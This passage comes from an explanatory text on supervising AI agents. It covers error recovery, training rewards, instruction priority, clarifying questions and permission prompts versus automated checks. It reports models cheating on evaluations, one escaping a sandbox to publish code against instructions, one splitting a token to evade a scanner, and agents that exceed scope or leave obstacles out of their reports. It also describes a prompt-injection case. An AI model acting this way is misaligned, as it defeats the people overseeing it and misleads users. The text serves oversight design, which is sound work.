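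The position of an error message also affects the next call. Woo and colleagues tested open models on temporary errors, where the right action was to repeat the call. When the harness left the error in the tool result, five of six models repeated the call at most 37% of the time. They then kept the failed call in the history and added a new user message that described the failure and recommended what to do. On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It did not measurably improve results on Kraishan's tasks, which include silent faults.

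Advice on recovering from errors can also make agents less successful. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents manage files and issues in an isolated copy of GitLab, a code-hosting service, and checked the final state. In the main comparison, recovery advice changed success by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 points relative to a neutral reminder, though missing outcomes made the last two results inconclusive. Gupta later revised the advice and tested it on six related tasks, where agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. Developers should therefore test recovery advice against a plain reminder before adding it to every error.

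### Training agents to recover

Developers can also train a model on failures. Kraishan reports that PALADIN, a 2025 method that trains agents on runs with deliberately inserted tool errors, raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Later gains on harder tests have been smaller.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks with faulty tools by whether the agent can succeed by retrying, has to switch to another tool, or should stop because nothing will work. When seven models attempted ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks with faulty tools, scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points.

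The researchers then tried two remedies on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using retail tasks it hadn't seen in training. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was a set of notes in the context window about alternative tools, rules for retrying and how often earlier runs had recovered from each error.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed with faulty tools |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.4% |
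| Recovery notes | 36.9% |
| Both | 40.8% |

With working tools, the original model completed 64.3% of tasks and the combination 63.9%, so the added robustness barely lowered the completion rate. The test with faults was severe, since each call had a 40% chance of failing until the task reached its fault limit. The notes were also improved during the test using the benchmark's assessment of each finished task, which a company handling real orders would often lack.

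### How outcomes become training rewards

Reinforcement learning turns what happened in the environment into a number. In slightly simplified form, the reward in *Bench2Robust* is

```
completed:      R = efficiency · repetition
not completed:  R = 0.3 · (required actions matched / required actions) · repetition

efficiency  =  1 − 0.02 · (steps beyond 12), but never below 0.3
```

The repetition factor is 1 for a normal run and drops to 0 if the agent makes the same call four times. Suppose the agent attempts one task four times. On the first attempt, it completes the task in 20 steps and receives a reward of 0.84. On the second and third, it gets four of six required actions right and then fails, receiving 0.2 each time. On the fourth, it makes the same call four times and receives 0.

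A widely used training method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the others. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, give the formula:

```
advantage(i)  =  ( R(i) − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group
```

The group's mean is 0.31 and its standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are about 1.67, −0.35, −0.35 and −0.98. Training makes the text of the first attempt more likely and the text of the other three less likely. If all four attempts had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from them. The reward includes partial credit because, without it, every attempt got the same score on 38% of the training tasks.

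Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless search in the first attempt along with the useful calls, and discourages a good diagnosis in the second because the task failed later. The problem grows with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues describe many efforts to reward individual steps instead, but judging steps takes a lot of work. One well-known project in mathematics needed 800,000 human labels.

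The reward also gives the agent no credit for stopping and telling Dana when no supplier has the boxes, although she would value that. The researchers left this credit out because it could teach the agent to give up too soon. They relied on the notes and on practice with impossible tasks to encourage this behavior instead.

### When the score and the goal diverge

An agent that learns from a score learns whatever raises it. Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding research agents only for their final answers may reinforce patterns that led to a right answer by chance, instead of answers grounded in evidence. An agent can also pass a check without doing the work during a single task. Suppose a harness marks Dana's request as finished when the stock record shows more than 200 boxes. The agent can pass that check by ordering boxes or by editing the record.

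METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating by a model can determine the result of a measurement. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

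| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measure of the model's ability. METR also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

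A check is more useful when the agent can't read the expected answers or change what the check measures. In the boxes example, the harness could withhold the tool that edits stock records and look for a matching order at Northfield. Someone also has to examine how the agent passed, because METR could tell cheating from success only by reading the attempts.

### Why tool output is not an instruction from the user

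Tool results often contain sentences that sound like orders. An error message might read "Enter the date as 2026-10-15", and a supplier's page might read "Call our sales team for current prices". Both give the agent information, but neither comes from Dana, and the people who wrote them can't decide for her what the agent may do.

The agent can still act on such text when the action serves Dana's request and stays within the scope of the task, meaning the actions and resources she has authorised. For example, it can change the format of a date. If she has told it not to contact anyone, it shouldn't call the sales team, so it should put "price by phone only" in her list and let her decide. A message that the minimum order is 1,000 boxes is also just a fact about Northfield. The agent can ask Dana about it but shouldn't double the order without her permission.

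This distinction is hard for a model to keep because Dana's request and the supplier's page both reach it as text in one context window. The harness labels each message with its source, and these labels influence models. Woo and colleagues cite a study in which models were 23 to 93 points more likely to correct a wrong claim when the same words no longer appeared as the model's own thought. But labels don't enforce the distinction, so the harness should take permissions only from Dana's own messages and approvals, and check each call against those permissions whatever the tool results contain.

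The harness can also blur the distinction by putting text written by software in a user message, as it does with the recovery note that Woo and colleagues tested. The note begins "Note from the tool runtime", but it appears only in the version of the conversation that the model receives, not in the history that Dana's application keeps. Woo and colleagues' software logs each such change on the server. A reviewer would need that log to see why the agent changed course and that Dana hadn't told it to.

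## How instructions, questions and interruptions keep the person's intent in the task

Dana's request is only one of several sets of instructions that the agent has to follow. The company that made the model trained it to follow the company's own rules. The developer of the application adds others, such as "never place an order above $1,000", to the standing instructions. Dana may have saved standing instructions too, such as "write to suppliers in English". Her request tells the agent what she wants today.

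### Which instruction takes priority

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies train their models to rank these sources. Broadly, the model company's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own. When two of Dana's own instructions conflict, the agent normally follows the later or more specific one. If she asks for one email in French, the agent should write that one in French and go back to English for the next.

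Suppose Dana asks for 1,500 boxes, which cost $1,290 in total. The developer's limit outranks her request, so the agent shouldn't place the order. It should tell her about the limit, because she can't see the developer's instructions and might think the supplier had refused. It also shouldn't split the purchase into two orders of $645, which would follow the wording of the limit but defeat its purpose.

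A model can still get this ranking wrong, and the ranking does nothing for an instruction that a summary has left out.

### Scope

An agent can achieve what Dana wants and still exceed the scope of its task, meaning the actions and resources she has authorised. Suppose she asks for Northfield's best price, and the agent finds a colleague's password in a shared folder, logs in to the colleague's account and gets a discount. The price is correct and useful, but Dana never authorised the agent to use that account.

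People rarely spell out everything an agent may and may not do. Dana's request implies permission to search the web but not to use the password, although she mentioned neither. The agent has to infer the limits, and a persistent agent will run into more of them than one that gives up when the public page shows no price.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that gave a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request (a public proposal to change the code on GitHub). A sandbox should have blocked access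 to GitHub, but the model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and published the result.

The usual ranking easily settles this conflict, since one instruction came from the people who set the task and the other from text the model read along the way. Earlier models gave up on the pull request because they couldn't get out of the sandbox, so the fact that they stayed within scope is little evidence that they respected the instruction.

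OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record submissions cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the first attempt, so the model split the token in two and rejoined it when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A person who reads such a message in time can stop the agent, but the agent doesn't gain permission by sending it.

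OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI gives no counts. It describes the missed actions as low-severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which did no harm because it timed out.

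### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. In September, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship model of that name never went beyond the authorised target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

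Outside tests were less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in simulations, UK AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through the software it depends on. The two results are compatible, but they show that a perfect score on one scope test may not carry over to another.

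OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In some internal tests, the model exceeded its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some it didn't accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation or on how it described its work to users. Mint adds that the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The speedrun case involves the same trade-off.

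OpenAI has since released other models. It says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely to stay within scope than GPT-5.6 Terra (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). On 17 November it announced GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the Substack writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so the new version seems to have fixed only part of the problem. If Dana's agent hits a limit, she still can't rely on it to say so in its closing message.

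### When an agent should ask

An agent that isn't sure what Dana wants can ask her, but a question takes up her time. It should ask when

```
(1 − p) · W  >  Q
```

An agent should ask when (1 − p) × W is greater than Q, where p is the chance that its best guess is right, W is the loss from a wrong guess and Q is the loss from asking. Suppose Dana wants suppliers compared by price, and the agent doesn't know whether to include delivery charges. Redoing the comparison would take 40 minutes, and answering a question would take Dana 3. If the agent is 90% confident, guessing would lose 4 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 95%, the average loss falls to 2 minutes, so it should go ahead. The two options are equal at 92.5%.

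A wrong guess does more harm when the action can't be undone. Suppose Dana asks the agent to email "the forecast" to Northfield, and there are two files with that name. One contains prices from Northfield's competitors. If the agent sent that one, Dana would spend ten hours dealing with the consequences.

| Action | Confidence | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Ask, at 3 minutes? |
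|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare suppliers | 90% | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Compare suppliers | 95% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| Email the forecast | 95% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Email the forecast | 99% | 600 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |

Guessing would now make sense only if the agent were more than 99.5% confident, and nobody should trust its estimate to half a percentage point. Even in the first example, an agent that reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time would guess when it should have asked, and each guess would waste an average of 6 minutes. For actions like the email, the developer can have the harness ask every time. The agent can also save the email as a draft, so that after a wrong guess Dana only has to swap the attachment.

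Researchers have proposed similar rules. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing information, recommends asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption, though it doesn't assign a value to the user's time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty and improve its use of tools. In the paper's example, the agent asks after a tool call has failed. Waiting for a failure wouldn't work for the forecast, because the tool call that emails the wrong file would succeed.

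An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. A line such as "These prices include delivery" takes Dana a few seconds to read and lets her catch a wrong guess, although by then the agent has already done the work. Stating the assumption and proceeding makes sense for the comparison but not for the email.

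### How agents handle incomplete requests

An agent can't apply any of these rules unless it notices that something is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack a fact needed for the answer. "Move the review to Friday" is ambiguous if Dana has two reviews, both of which the agent can see in her calendar. "Find the earliest delivery date" is clear, but the answer will be wrong if the warehouse is closed that day and nobody has told the agent. Underspecified requests are harder to detect because nothing in them points to the missing fact.

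*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that the same request can be underspecified in one context and complete in another. If Dana has only one review this week, the agent doesn't need to ask which one she means.

By default, models tend to ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, ten models consistently asked too few, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to make up missing arguments for tool calls. In a third, models struggled to ask good questions even after they had detected an ambiguity. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs tasks in which the agent should hold back with similar ones in which it should act, which makes it possible to detect an agent that asks every time.

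Telling models to ask doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They use reinforcement learning instead, with one reward for how useful a question is and another for asking only when the request is ambiguous. The first reward compares how likely a fixed reference model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

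```
gain  =  ln P(correct answer | with reply)  −  ln P(correct answer | without reply)
```

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is about 1.39, and a reply that changes nothing has a gain of zero. A developer can calculate the gain in training, where the correct answer is known, but a harness can't use it to evaluate a question during Dana's task.

Missing facts can make a model's plan infeasible. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. When information was missing, the models' first plans were infeasible on 58% to 98% of the tasks, depending on the model. When the models had all the facts from the start, the range was 5% to 28%. Good questions and complete answers could reduce infeasible plans by roughly that difference at most.

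The agents were poor at choosing which facts to ask about. Their questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similarly worded facts that would not. The gap would be much larger if the agents could tell which facts mattered.

People's answers were incomplete too. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, people who replied to an incorrect plan failed 43% of the time to mention the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a simulated user. Many tests of clarifying questions use simulated users, so these tests may overstate how much asking helps.

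The asking rule assumes that the answer will provide the needed fact. If a question gets that fact only with probability r, the agent should ask only when r · (1 − p) · W exceeds Q. If Dana's replies were as incomplete as the participants', r would be 0.57. At 90% confidence, the question about delivery charges would then save 2.3 minutes on average but take 3, so asking would no longer be worthwhile. However, the participants were reacting to a flawed plan, and a direct question such as "Should prices include delivery?" would probably get a complete answer more often.

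Asking the user more questions does not reliably improve an agent's performance. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), agents questioned a simulated user before starting software tasks. Their performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, because the extra answers added irrelevant or unusable information to the context window. Asking one question about the choice that most affects the result is usually better than asking many.

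Agents that don't ask may also change the task. *LHAW* reports that some of them cut corners or removed restrictions when information was missing. If Dana's agent can't find a supplier that delivers by 16 October, it might drop the deadline and present the cheapest supplier as the answer.

### Interrupting an agent

Dana can interrupt the agent without waiting for it to ask a question. When she does, the harness stops the model from making further calls and adds her message to the context window. The harness can't undo finished calls, and a call that is still running may take effect anyway. If she interrupts to correct a delivery address, she needs to know whether Northfield already has the order. The agent may also need to revisit earlier decisions because of her message. If she says that delivery time matters more than price, it should look again at the suppliers it rejected as too expensive.

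Somebody also has to notice the problem and act on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

### Anthropic's study of questions and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents. Anthropic analysed sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls that other companies' agents made through its public service. The data covers late 2025 and early 2026.

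The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked something or had to stop. The 99.9th percentile of stretch length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run every action without a permission prompt in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

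On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The table gives the most common reasons for stopping, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

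| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
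| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were about vague requests, but 35% offered a choice, which also let people direct the work. If Dana's calendar agent had offered her both free slots on Friday, she would have chosen between them herself.

All of this evidence comes from one provider, Anthropic, and the figures for Claude Code mostly describe software work. Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and the researchers couldn't read the underlying data because of privacy rules. Anthropic could see tool calls on its public service but couldn't link them into sessions. Some human involvement was found in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both shares are upper bounds, because the researchers found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

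### Whether experienced users still supervise

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. This is plausible because people who no longer see approval prompts would have to interrupt the agent to correct it, and about a third of interruptions did add context or corrections.

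The two averages don't show that the same people ran sessions without prompts and interrupted those same sessions more often. Suppose experienced users interrupted 5% of turns in the 40% of their sessions that ran without prompts. If all sessions had the same number of turns, they would have to interrupt 11.7% of turns in the other 60% to reach the overall 9%. They would then be supervising the sessions without prompts no more closely than beginners supervise theirs.

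A higher interruption rate can have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. New users may correct the agent by refusing an action at a prompt, so part of the increase could come from experienced users making the same corrections by interrupting instead. At least 31% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because the person had enough help or wanted to take over. Interruptions for those reasons show that someone was present, but not that they were checking the work.

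A stronger test would compare interruptions in sessions with and without prompts, for the same person and similar tasks. A developer could also plant harmless errors in some sessions and count how many of them people catch before the agent finishes. The February figures show that experienced users step in more often per turn, but not whether they step in when intervention is needed.

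## Human approval of individual actions

A permission prompt is a request that a person approve or refuse one action before it runs. It can protect Dana even if the model has forgotten her instructions, but only if she notices when something is wrong, and people often don't.

### How a permission prompt works

Suppose the agent is ready to order Dana's 45 cm boxes from Northfield.

1. The model writes a call to `create_order`, and the harness compares it with stored rules. In Anthropic's kit for developers, a call that an earlier rule or setting has approved never reaches the function that asks a person.
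2. If no rule settles the matter, the harness holds the call and shows it to Dana.
3. Dana approves or refuses. Her approval should cover only the arguments she saw, so the harness should ask again if they change.
4. The harness either runs the call and returns the result, or tells the model that she refused.

Dana may be away when the prompt appears. In one example from Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the software waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense claim and records who approved it. In another, it sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24.

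The agent also shouldn't start steps that depend on the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps acting while it waits, a refusal may arrive too late. For example, the agent could already have emailed the warehouse a delivery date for an order that Dana then refuses.

If a person refuses an action without saying why, the agent may be unable to tell what to do next. Dana might refuse because the address is wrong, in which case the agent should correct it, or because she no longer wants boxes, in which case it shouldn't try another supplier. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

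### Sorting actions by risk

A harness can reserve approval prompts for the actions that matter most, based on how easily Dana could undo them, whom they affect and how much they could cost.

| Action | Can Dana undo it? | Reach | Possible cost | Sensible handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search past orders | Nothing to undo | Her own records | Almost none | Run it |
| Edit the supplier shortlist | Yes, from the file's history | Her own files | Minutes | Run it and show the change |
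| Order 500 boxes | Until Northfield ships them | A supplier | $430 | Ask |
| Email a price forecast | No | Outside the company | Hours or more | Ask, or save a draft |
| Delete the order database | Only from a backup | The whole company | Days | Block it |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a similar division in its coding agent. The agent can read and search without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because the user can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Most other actions, including shell commands (text commands to the computer) and calls to outside services, go to an automated check.

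Practitioners make similar distinctions. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions in Salerno's survey, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, so reading isn't always a low-risk action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) therefore treats access to private information as a separate risk category, along with spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting something.

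Placing an action in a tier requires more than the tool's name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. To judge the command, a reviewer needs to know the project's current state and what the command would change.

Whether a user should approve an action can also depend on earlier steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the user can see the problem only if the approval prompt shows where the file's contents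 came from.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs to know the target of the action, the present state, the exact change and the reason for it. This invented prompt for Dana's order leaves most of that out:

```
Allow create_order?
{"supplier": "S-118", "sku": "NP-45", "qty": 500, "addr": 2}

[Allow]   [Refuse]
```

A better prompt for the same call would look like this:

```
Place this order with Northfield Packaging?

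You said         "Take the 45 cm boxes, $430 is fine."
Now              120 boxes in stock, no open order
Change           Order 500 boxes (45 cm) for $430, arriving 15 October
Deliver to       Mill Lane warehouse (Northfield's default address)
Undo             Free cancellation until Northfield ships
Agent's reason   Stock is below your limit of 200

[Place order]   [Change something]   [Refuse and say why]
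```

Mill Lane is the company's old warehouse. Dana would probably notice this in the better prompt, but with the poor one she would have to know what `"addr": 2` means to notice it. The harness should use the call and stored records to fill in every line except the agent's reason, because the agent's description could be wrong.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, which people without technical training typically can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving agents. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

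Hossain and colleagues measured how much the contents of an approval prompt matter. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
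| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. Organising them this way didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the facts were organised around the consequence. The best screen took twice as long to read as the shortest, and people using it still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

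### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one prompt in a hundred deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The figure for plans shows that people object to some requests, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to change a detail.

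People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This suggests that people find the prompts a burden, as does the increase in auto-approval as users gain experience.

In Salerno's survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers may be lower. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

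### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate model checks the riskier actions. The model compares each one with the user's request and a set of rules, then allows or blocks it. The agent receives the reason for any block and can look for a safer way to continue.

To compare this check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved.

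The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped the other 137.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

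Adding human approval as a backup to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people stopped just 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. People might do better if they saw fewer prompts, but the test didn't measure that.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even if the testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped only about 179 commands instead of 143. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, so showing them fewer prompts wouldn't be enough unless each one was also easier to judge.

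### How much weight the test can bear

Anthropic paid for the study and published it in an announcement for its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete a month of their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real overreach can be harder to recognise. In March, an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 89% measures how much danger the check stops. The August article gives no comparable rate of false blocks for the test with the paid testers, so we don't know how much useful work the check interrupted in that test.

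Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using another model to grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but people chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

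The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, objects that auto mode's check would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If an agent attempted ten such commands and the misses were independent, the check would stop all ten only about 31% of the time.

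Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in content that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without the check or any permission prompts, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so almost all the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage even when both the person and the check miss something.

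No outside group appears to have repeated the test with human reviewers. Studies of other systems give partial support. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where data came from and used it to block actions. For one agent, runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. Yan cites an outside benchmark, AmPermBench, on which automated permission systems missed some escalations.

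Independent studies have also found people doing much better than 13.6%. Hossain's volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the most basic prompt. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the task. Such actions made up half of the requests in one study and 7 of 18 in the other, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. People probably check more carefully when they keep finding problems, but the studies also used different tasks and participants, so it's unclear how much of the gap this explains.

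### What people still direct when a check decides

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. People who had already chosen a different default could keep it, but many others will have switched, without choosing to, from approving actions to relying on a check.

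Dana would still write the request, and she could still interrupt the agent or return to manual approval. Anthropic's documentation says that rules forbidding a tool apply in every mode. Auto mode sets aside a user's very broad rules for allowing commands, because they would let too many commands skip the check. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

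However, the check only tests whether an action is safe and within the request, not which of two harmless options Dana would want. Moving her budget review to 14:00 would probably pass, even if she would have preferred 16:00. An order for delivery to the old warehouse might also pass, since the supplier, product and price match what she approved.

The prompt for each action was mainly for safety, but it also let Dana catch such things. If a developer replaces the prompts with a check, Dana needs another way to make those choices, such as an editable plan, a question about the meeting time or a confirmation of the delivery address.

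Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. That advice is sensible, but the study gives little reason to expect an ordinary approval prompt to be enough. Reviewers need time and a clear account of the change's effects.

### Approving everything, approving by risk and reviewing afterwards

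Yan compared three ways of giving permission in an experiment with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Yan registered the main analysis in advance.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Total time per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
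|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| Model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| Person sets a rule for each kind of consequence | 10.9 | 129 s, including setting the rules | 40% |

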